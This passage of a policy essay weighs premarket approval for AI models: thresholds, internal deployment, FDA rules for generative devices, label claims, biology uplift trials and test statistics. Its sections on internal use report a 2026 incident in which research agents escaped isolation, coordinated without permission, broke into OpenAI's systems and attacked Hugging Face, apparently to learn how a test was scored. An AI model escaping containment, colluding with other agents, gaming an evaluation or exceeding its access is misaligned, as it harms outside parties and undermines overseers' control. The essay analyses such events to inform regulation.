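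A developer can also train a model less and let it use more computing power each time it answers a question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more at this stage can usually make up for about 100 times less in training. But according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), many current methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of computing power. This approach would also be expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, though someone who wants to break into one important computer system may need only a few good answers and could afford them. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing thresholds and found that none imposes any requirements on computing power used after training.

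Even if nobody tries to evade it, a compute threshold becomes less accurate as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler agree that training compute is a crude guide to risk. They argue that regulators should use it only to select models for closer review, then use better tests to decide what happens to those models.

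That answer works better for the laws in the table than it would for premarket approval. Sending a form to Brussels is a small burden for the developer of a harmless model, so lawmakers can set the threshold low. If developers had to wait months for permission, lawmakers would be under pressure to set it high, and a larger number of dangerous models would then fall below it.

Someone also has to keep the computing threshold up to date. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. In California, an early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced this power with annual recommendations to the legislature, according to the California Assembly. They also removed models below the computing threshold from the bill. Yet the final text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025),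 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk.

Some lawmakers would base the threshold on spending instead. A bill in Michigan would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. This test would cover a rich company that distilled a small model but exempt a poor company that did the same.

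### Measured ability

A model's abilities are a better guide to its dangers than the size of its training run, and the EU's rules reflect this. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a model falls under the stricter rules if it has "high impact capabilities", and using more than 10^25 operations in training only creates a presumption that it does. The developer may try to prove otherwise, and the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. The Commission's power would be useful for models made by distillation, which can be capable despite a small training run.

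The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The developer of a new model could argue that it falls below the threshold, even if it is just as good at helping a hacker as last year's best model. This may make sense for a law that aims to monitor the most advanced models. For premarket approval, a fixed list of dangerous abilities, like the one Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023, would make more sense, because a model doesn't become safer when a better one is developed.

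A fixed list requires someone to test a model before anyone knows whether it needs approval, which is costly if the law covers thousands of models. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Heim and Koessler report that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A developer could therefore stay just below the threshold for approval, even without meaning to deceive anyone, by testing a model early or without the tools that customers will add later.

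*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the same order as Heim and Koessler, with a compute threshold first and capability tests second. This is a sensible way to keep testing affordable. But a model below the compute threshold would not be tested, so the regulator would still need the power to require tests in such cases.

### Field of use

Neither approach would cover a simple program that rejects job applicants because of their race. A law can cover it by listing the fields in which AI needs review, as Learned-Miller and colleagues proposed for face recognition.

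South Korea uses both a list of fields and a computing threshold. A company that offers AI for a "high-impact" use must arrange human supervision, make a plan to protect users and document what it has done, according to Cooley (2026). It must also make an effort to assess the effects on people's basic rights before it puts the AI into a product. Like the laws on powerful models, these rules impose duties but do not require the company to get a licence.

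The developer of a general-purpose model can stay outside such a list by selling the model as a general assistant and forbidding customers to use it in the listed fields. Some of the worst harms, such as a model helping terrorists, don't belong to any field. No company will declare that as an intended use, so a law that requires approval only for declared uses won't cover it.

### Harm before release

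Drug law requires approval just before a product goes on sale, and most of the AI proposals would do the same. But companies use their most advanced models themselves first, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out, and an internal model can be more dangerous than the public version. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often work with versions that don't refuse harmful requests. A company may also let an internal model read its private code or start new training runs, which it wouldn't let a customer's chatbot do.

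In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped their intended isolation, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, had communicated without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored.

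A review before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that the company never planned to release. A review of OpenAI's public products would not have revealed much either, because the models in the incident were running without the usual safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls, it found that the models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than 100-fold.

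The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI developers, though the attack on Hugging Face was unusually large.

The incident is also awkward for supporters of premarket approval because it happened during a test of dangerous abilities. A regulator that demanded more evidence before release would probably make companies run more such tests, so it would need rules for running them safely as well as for judging the results.

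### Approval before internal use, or before training

One response is to require approval before a company uses a model internally. Existing laws cover internal use only partly. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and New York will require the same. The EU's rules can apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use, but they exempt systems made solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper say the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 has no way to punish a company for what it does with a model it never releases.

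It is also hard to tell when internal use begins. A product has a launch date, but a company may retrain an internal model every week and connect it to a new tool the next day. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. In OpenAI's case, agents had begun to communicate and reach the internet without permission in May, while the company was still training research models. Requiring approval before staff could use the finished model would have come too late to prevent this.

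The earliest point at which a regulator could require approval is before training starts. The EU already asks developers to estimate a model's training compute before the main run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the compute threshold. A law could turn this notice into a request for permission. But the regulator would have little evidence about the model itself, so it could judge only the company and its plans, such as how it will contain the model and who will monitor it. If the regulator refused, nobody would find out whether the model would have been safe, and people would lose any benefits it might have brought.

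### Could approval come in stages?

The FDA deals with a similar problem by giving permission twice, first to test a drug in people and later to sell it. An AI law could copy this. Before a large training run, a developer would show the regulator how it planned to contain and monitor the model. Before connecting the model to the internet or to the company's own systems, it would show results from tests in isolation. After these reviews, it would apply to release the model to the public. At the early stages, work could go ahead unless the regulator objected within 30 days, as is the case for drug trials.

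The first of these reviews might not have stopped the July attack. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through weaknesses nobody had known about, so an official who read the plan would probably have approved it.

The conditions attached to the approval could have helped more. OpenAI found that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One of its teams had also seen early signs of trouble in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious those signs were. If OpenAI had been required to report such signs to a regulator with the power to halt the work, the regulator would have had about six weeks to act.

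The comparison with drugs is weaker in other respects. A drug trial uses the same compound the company tested on animals, but a model changes throughout its training, so permission given before training starts covers a model that doesn't exist yet. The closest equivalent to an animal study is a test of a smaller model, which may lack the ability that makes the larger one dangerous.

The risks also fall on different people. An early drug trial mainly endangers its volunteers, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. A drug company can do its first laboratory work without the FDA's permission because a drug that poisons a rat does no harm outside the building, whereas the attack on Hugging Face began in an AI laboratory.

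For that stage, nuclear power may be a better model than medicine. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in. Something similar might be practical for the largest AI developers, since fewer than ten appeared to have trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations by the end of 2024. The number has probably grown since. But inspectors at those companies would not be monitoring a smaller firm that had copied much of a large model's capability with a tenth of the computing power.

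## Stating the intended use of a general-purpose model

A company seeking approval for a drug names a disease and a group of patients, and the FDA asks whether the drug does those patients more good than harm. But people use the same chat model to fix code, practise French and ask about a rash, and its developer discovers many of these uses only after release. Without a defined use and group of users, a reviewer can't tell whose benefits to count, which risks to weigh against them, or whom to recruit for a trial.

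Averaging over all the uses doesn't help much, because the result depends on what people ask the model, which a laboratory test can't predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 coding conversations do one unit of net good and 1,000 health conversations do two units of net harm. If a fifth of all conversations are about health, 1,000 of them do 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units of net good. If the share rises to two-fifths, the result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and the same model does more harm than good.

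Many drugs have several uses too, but their makers have to list them and provide evidence for each. Nobody could write a complete list of a chat model's uses.

### Safety depends on who is using the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the objection further in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024). They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because safety depends on where and how people use the model.

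Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and a link to the details. The malicious part is the web page, which the model has no access to. The only sure way to stop the model from helping would be to make it refuse to write emails. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory methods, so the only sure way to prevent a model from helping them would be to make it refuse all bioengineers. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context afterwards.

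If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the answer will always be yes when a reviewer asks whether people can misuse a model. They would put most defences outside the model, such as in the filters that catch phishing emails whoever wrote them. They also think misuse is easier to catch afterwards than to prevent, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more about a person's purpose than a single request.

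This argument is convincing for deliberate misuse, their main subject. They accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context. They also make an exception for people who rely too much on a model's medical or legal advice, where they say studying the model makes sense. That is a large exception for a regulator, since a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol is wrong no matter who asks. They think the argument is weaker for accidents, and it barely applies to a case like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where the models did the damage without a malicious user.

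The phishing example is also dated. In 2024, a model typically wrote the email and a person did the rest. An agent that builds the malicious page, writes the email and sends it has the whole scheme in its context, although a careful attacker can still split the work between several accounts.

### How the FDA handles generative AI

Every medical device needs a stated use, so the FDA should have an easier time than a general AI regulator. It has still moved slowly on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with a generative one.

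A generative product can go beyond its stated use. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) gives the example of an app that looks up whether a herb and a drug interact. The agency generally doesn't enforce its device rules against ordinary software like this, because the risk is low. A generative version with the same stated use might also recommend a different herb and drug, which is advice about treatment. A program meant to summarize a doctor's appointment could add a diagnosis that the doctor never made.

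In both cases the product would function as a medical device even though its maker had claimed nothing new. A disclaimer may not protect the maker, because the FDA also considers a product's design and distribution when deciding its intended use.

Who the user is also matters. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let the professional independently check the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on it, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA relaxed its reading of this law in January 2026. It will now ease enforcement for some software that gives a professional a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's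 *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). But its device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

So a program that says "this looks like eczema, try a steroid cream" might need no review if it advises doctors, but could be a medical device if it advises patients. A general chatbot often can't determine whether a doctor or a patient is asking, and the new guidance does not address this problem. The FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to promote AI, but as *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out, it never specifically mentions AI.

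A developer might try to keep a chatbot from acting as a medical device by instructing it to follow the FDA's guidelines. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this approach on two popular language models in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. Despite the instructions, the models readily gave the kind of advice that only an authorized device should give, across a range of clinical scenarios.

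The researchers were trying to induce these failures, so their result doesn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter them. The models are also old now. But the study shows that a developer's instruction is weak evidence of what a model will do. A reviewer would need to run this kind of test before believing a label that ruled out medical advice.

### How wide can a stated use be?

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical therapy device built on a language model. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) gives the device's intended use as treating major depression in adults aged 22 or older who are not in therapy. A doctor would have to prescribe it.

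The experts could discuss this device much as they would a drug. They wanted trials to measure outcomes suited to the condition in participants who resembled real patients, and they wanted a doctor to rule out physical causes of the symptoms before prescribing the device. The label would state who could prescribe it, what its limits were and how the maker had shown that it worked.

The FDA then widened the imaginary label in stages. The company would sell the device without a prescription, then let it diagnose people who had never seen a doctor, then have it treat several conditions related to sadness. A further change would open it to children. The committee was more comfortable with mild symptoms than with severe depression. For the wider uses it wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, and it suggested testing whether the device worked as well on its own as one with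 human involvement. A children's version would need separate large trials and a separate design for each age group.

A language model can therefore have an intended use narrow enough to test. But the evidence needed grows quickly as the use widens, and a chatbot meant for anyone to discuss anything is far beyond the last stage the committee considered.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the committee's chair excluded widely available AI tools from the discussion of AI for mental health. Yet nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health, a researcher told the meeting, according to MedTech Dive. Commercial chatbots remain outside FDA regulation, though OpenAI moved closer to it in January 2026 with ChatGPT Health. McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory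 divide*, noted that professional use of the product could bring the company under the agency's rules.

### An exam instead of a list of uses

Society already approves doctors as general-purpose advisers without listing every use of their advice. A medical school can't test a student on every case she will meet in her career, so it examines her on a sample, and she then works under supervision.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on reviewing generative devices in a similar way. The maker would first test the device on standard sets of questions, then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the device could, for example, process real cases while doctors ignored its output. The amount of evidence required could depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

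This is the best answer so far to the complaint that nobody can test every input, but it has two weaknesses. First, an exam works for doctors partly because a person who can answer hard questions about the heart can nearly always answer easy ones, whereas a language model may fail an easy question if it is worded strangely. Second, somebody has to set the pass mark. Lenz objects that the FDA didn't explain how a maker should decide in advance what counts as acceptable output from a product whose output varies.

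The FDA also took no position on whether it has the legal power to do this. Some lawyers doubt its authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The exam would apply only to medical devices, each with its own intended use. A regulator of general chatbots would need exams in law, chemistry, child safety and many other subjects, and would still have to decide what to do with a model that passed some and failed others.

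### Approving each application

One reply to the intended-use objection is to review the products that companies build on a general-purpose model instead of the model itself. The FDA prefers this approach. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not the underlying model by itself.

Reviewing a specific application gives the reviewer a defined use to evaluate. If a company builds an app that helps nurses decide which patients to see first, the FDA can ask whether it does that safely. The company has to prove that the whole product works, even though it probably rents the model from a larger firm that may not reveal its training data.

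The FDA has suggested a partial remedy, the master file, which it already uses elsewhere. The model's developer would send the agency confidential information, and an app's maker could refer to it with permission but without seeing it. MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who compares this to a gel capsule supplier telling the FDA how it makes the capsule while keeping the recipe from the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing would be voluntary and would not authorize the model for any medical use.

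Reviewing applications also gives companies a reason to keep their products just short of the point where review is required. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* describes where that point might fall in a cancer clinic. An agent that drafts notes for a doctor to sign is helping with paperwork, but once it proposes orders that a hospital computer can carry out, it looks like a medical device. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who works on FDA matters, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space."

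That may be fine if the excluded tools are safer. The more serious problem is that some harms involve no specific application. For example, a person who asks a general chatbot about chest pain isn't using a medical app.

### Treating unlisted uses as off-label

A regulator could instead approve a model for a short list of uses and treat everything else as off-label. The developer would have to provide evidence for the listed uses and could not advertise the model for any others.

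Drug law has worked this way for decades, but a patient usually gets an off-label drug from a doctor, who knows something about the patient and could lose their licence for prescribing badly. People can use a chatbot without any such professional involved. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, general-purpose models already come with warnings against using them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them for health decisions anyway.

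A ban on advertising unapproved uses would also do little. Most of Neurontin's profit came from such uses despite the ban on off-label promotion, and a chat model doesn't need promotion, because anyone who has it for coding can also ask it about a rash. Tutt's proposed penalties for off-label use make sense for a company that puts highway software in a city bus, but much less sense for a worried parent who asks about a rash.

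Software has an advantage over a pill because it can refuse unapproved uses. A developer could make the model turn away questions outside the approved list, much as Learned-Miller and colleagues wanted face recognition software to reject a blank photograph. The regulator would have to test those refusals, given what Weissman and colleagues found, and weigh the harm they could do. A person who can't get a doctor's appointment would lose a source of information that may well have been right. A model that refused everything off its list would also no longer be general-purpose.

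### Asking only about dangerous abilities

The regulator could also stop weighing benefits and instead check whether the model has any ability on a fixed list, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and if so, whether its safeguards contain that ability. This check doesn't require anyone to state an intended use, so it covers harms that no developer would put on a label.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nearly all dangerous abilities are also useful. They would instead assess *marginal risk*, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with the internet and existing models. Working with a larger group, they found that open models, which anyone can download, added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a lot in making intimate images of people without their consent.

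Their finding on software flaws concerned the models of early 2024, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies' computers. A reviewer would need to measure marginal risk again for each new generation of models. That weakens the case against model-level review, since the tests can inform a release decision only if somebody runs them before the release.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) sensibly answers the broader claim by arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or setting around it, so a general rule against either is unhelpful. OpenAI's repeat of its July test supports this, since ChatGPT's usual controls could make the models far less likely to break into systems. A regulator that wanted to know whether a danger was "contained" would have to approve the model together with such controls,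 and the approval could not cover a version that people download and run without them.

This reply largely meets the objection for the worst kinds of misuse, but it does so by leaving out everyday harm. A model could pass every test on the list and still give terrible advice about a child's fever.

### Dividing the duties

The last reply is to give duties to both the model's developer and whoever deploys it. Only the developer knows how the model was trained, but a hospital that uses it can check how it performs on its own patients. In 2024 the FDA's advisers recommended sharing responsibility among manufacturers, health systems and the professionals who use the tools, according to the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024).

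The danger is that everyone will blame somebody else. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers are already lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That argument is good for a model's general error rate, but poor for a hospital that uses a tool meant for adults on its children's ward.

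A law could avoid some of this by assigning each duty to the party that can test for the problem. The developer would test for dangerous abilities and report what it knows about errors. The deployer would state a use and prove that the product works for it. Master files would help if they were compulsory, because deployers could then rely on information that only the developer has.

This reply combines the best parts of the other three and seems the most workable. But it depends on a separate company deploying the model for a particular purpose. OpenAI both makes its models and runs ChatGPT, so no second company has to state a use, and the question of what to put on the label is still unresolved.

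### A label for one chat model

Suppose a developer wants approval for a chat model that people use for coding, tutoring and health questions. Its draft label might contain the claims below, some precise and some closer to advertising.

| Claim on the label | How a reviewer could test it | Can the test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Coding:** for programmers who check the code. Fixes at least 60% of reported faults without breaking anything else | Try it on faults from projects too recent to be in its training data | Yes, for similar projects |
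| **Coding:** safe for any software project | No test covers every project | No |
| **Tutoring:** for pupils aged 13 to 15 who also have a teacher. After a term, they do better in algebra than pupils with a textbook | Assign classes at random, then set an exam without the model | Yes, for similar schools |
| **Tutoring:** helps every child reach their potential | Nobody can measure a child's potential | No |
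| **Health:** for adults who want general information. Urges at least 99% of users who describe an emergency to call for help | Send it realistic messages that doctors have judged to be emergencies | Yes, for similar messages |
| **Health:** never diagnoses an illness | Try to make it diagnose one | Only if it fails |
| **All uses:** adds little to what a person could already do to make a biological weapon | Compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools | Partly, and only until the existing tools improve |

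The claims that a reviewer can test name a user, a task and a number. Their weakness is the word "similar" in the last column. A model may recognize a heart attack in a clearly written test message but miss it when someone mentions a sore arm halfway through a long conversation about work, so the test would need to include messages of both kinds.

If the model responds correctly to 299 emergency messages in a row, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it will respond correctly to at least 99% of such messages. But if people describe 10,000 emergencies to the model every day, a 1% failure rate means 100 missed emergencies a day. To show with the same confidence that the model misses no more than one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 correct responses in a row.

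The claim that the model never diagnoses is the hardest to keep, because a single diagnosis would disprove it and even thousands of failed attempts to get one wouldn't prove it. The developer could instead claim a rate, such as fewer than one diagnosis in 1,000 health conversations. It could also claim that the model does diagnose people, and prove that it does so well. The FDA already focuses its oversight on software that gives patients their own diagnosis, so in the United States this last claim would probably make the chat model a medical device.

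A developer might prefer to delete the health section from the label, even though people would still ask the model about their health. To prevent this, a regulator could base the label on what people do with the model as well as on what its maker claims. In 2024, the FDA's advisers discussed an interim phase of deployment before a large-scale release. In such a phase, a developer could release the chat model to a limited group and count what people used it for. The regulator could then require evidence for any use that was common or dangerous enough. A percentage alone would be a bad cut-off, because 1% of 100 million conversations is still a million.

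Some conversations will still not be properly covered by any section. If a programmer with diabetes asks for code that calculates her insulin dose, the model may write a program that runs without errors but gives the wrong dose. The program would pass the coding test, and the health test would not have included such a request.

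## Setting the evidence: trials and tests of AI safety

The draft label's last claim was that the chat model adds little to a person's existing ability to make a biological weapon. A reviewer could check this with an *uplift trial*, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Uplift trials are the closest thing AI safety has to a clinical trial. In the best of them, researchers randomly choose who gets the model, as they would choose which patients get a new drug.

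Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they assign safer tasks that need some of the same skills. Two studies of this kind, published in February 2026, tested many of the same language models and got very different results.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public randomized trial of whether language models help novices with biology laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety filters, so the trial came closer to measuring their capabilities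 than the help they would give with safeguards in place.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five laboratory tasks, alone and without instruction. Together the tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they could not choose a more favorable one later. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them, but participants knew their own group because they could tell whether they had been given a chatbot.

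The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If the models made no difference, the group with models would do at least this well by chance about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The other results were more favorable to the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the model group. A pooled analysis of all the tasks found a typical improvement of about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the researchers chose that analysis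 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

The trial's main weakness is that the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and treated the tasks separately, so the trial can't show whether a novice could set up and complete a whole project.

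### Biology on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, all done on a computer rather than in a laboratory. The longest took up to 13 hours. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with language models and without them. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with models or without. Everyone could search the web.

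According to the paper, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of right answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so people with models were right roughly three and a half times as often. The difference matters when comparing studies. In the laboratory trial, models raised success at growing cells by a quarter, which is an odds ratio of about 1.8.

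The group using AI models did better on seven of the eight problem sets. On the eighth, everyone received the key scientific paper, which may have made the models less useful, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. Experts without AI answered four of the sets, and novices with models outscored them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot knows as much as a virologist.

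Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure is worrying, but it includes people who didn't mention the safeguards, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards failed.

This is weaker evidence than the laboratory trial in most respects. Ten people produced the results for six of the eight problem sets, so one unusually able or careless participant could noticeably change them. Those ten alternated between conditions in a fixed order instead of being assigned at random. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. A few found questions from two of the sets online, and the researchers couldn't rule out that people in the comparison group had secretly used a model.

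### Why the results differ

The models explain little of the difference between the two studies' results, because participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The laboratory trial's main result is compatible with anything from a 76% fall in success to a 2.6-fold rise, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling, but a 3.5-fold improvement lies outside that range.

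The obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill as well as knowledge. A novice can copy a model's correct answer to a written question, but in a laboratory she has to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. That could be why so many participants preferred videos to text.

There is also evidence that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, looking at a planning stage that required no manual skill. By the original count, 56 people in the model group had requested the correct materials. But the notebooks showed that only 29 then used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12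 of 56) that the original count implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues can't tell whether the people with bad plans would have failed anyway. They are from RAND, a research organization, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose researchers also worked on the computer study. Their explanation fits the trial researchers' observation that models often gave wrong answers at this stage. It also makes the trial much less reassuring, because a developer can fix a model's bad advice more easily than it can give a novice manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes.

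The laboratory trial was better designed and measured something closer to the danger that a regulator worried about weapons wants to prevent. But its models were out of date by the time the results appeared, so a regulator would be wrong to treat it as evidence about a model submitted for approval today.

### When a null result helps the applicant

A drug company hopes its trial will find a difference between two groups, whereas a developer seeking approval for its model would hope to find none. A regulator would therefore have to worry about different mistakes, because most flaws in a trial make a difference harder to find. If the law approved any model that produced no statistically significant uplift, the easiest way to pass would be to recruit too few people and give them too little time.

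The laboratory trial would have passed such a test, even though its main result can't rule out that the model makes success two and a half times as likely. A better rule would make the developer show that uplift is below a limit set in advance. The whole 95% interval would have to fall under the limit, so a small or careless trial would hurt the applicant. Drug researchers do something similar in *non-inferiority trials*, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an old one.

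This rule would require much larger trials. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without the model, as in the laboratory trial, and the limit is twice that rate. If the model makes no difference, the developer would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of proving that it is under the limit. That is six times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited, with each person taking part for eight weeks.

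Someone would also have to choose the limit, because it can't be derived from statistics. Doubling a novice's chance of picking a lock may be tolerable, while a much smaller increase in the chance of starting a pandemic may not be. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift is enough to matter.

Comparison groups that don't use AI are also becoming harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI, and that participants may use chatbots at home or share what they learn. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions, but such use might change the results of a trial whose participants could use better models at home.

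A regulator could accept this and compare each new model with the models people already have. That would measure marginal risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But small increases can accumulate. If each of five successive models raised success by 30% over the one before, none would look alarming by itself, but together they would raise it 3.7-fold. The FDA has the same problem with medical devices it clears by comparison with older ones. A regulator could avoid it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, as long as it can still find people to work that way.

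Researchers have begun to write standards for these trials. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run them. The interviewees said that models changed quickly and that participants' skill with AI varied widely. In the laboratory trial, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5 partway through, and the participants got access to it. The interviewees' solutions included shared libraries of tasks and testing systems that keep a record of each version.

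*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further, with 33 guidelines. One of them sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect, stricter than the usual 0.05. This is sensible in research, where the usual worry is a false discovery, but in a safety review it could do harm by making it harder to establish that a model is dangerous. A regulator could keep the guidelines on design and reporting but would need its own rule for approval decisions.

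Some researchers would rather not have a single pass-or-fail result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol on volunteers, concludes that formal statistical tests make little sense for uplift studies. It recommends describing in detail how a model changes what people do, partly because nobody currently uses the results for a yes-or-no decision. Premarket approval would be such a decision. Still, the laboratory trial supports the paper's point about detail, since the trial's main outcome alone would have hidden the model group's lead at 21 of 22 steps.

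### What clean tests on the model can prove

Testers can also question the model without participants, which is much cheaper and lets them run thousands of tests overnight. A single failure proves that the model can fail, but passing every test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and testers can calculate how much weaker.

Suppose the model fails in a fraction *p* of all conversations. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

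(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After *n* tests without a failure, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When *n* is large, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Tutt's figure of 265 million miles without a fatal accident came from the same calculation.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the reviewer still can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At an illustrative billion queries a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero. But to show with 95% confidence that the model would fail no more than once a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

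Even this calculation flatters the model, because it depends on several assumptions that are hard to meet:

- **The tests are independent.** If testers write 100 questions and reword each one 100 times, they may learn little more than they would from 100 tests. With 100 tests, the bound is 3%.
- **The tests are a random sample of real use.** Testers tend to write clear questions in good English, and real users often don't.
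- **The testers notice every failure.** If a model gives a wrong dose that looks plausible, the tester may mark it as correct.
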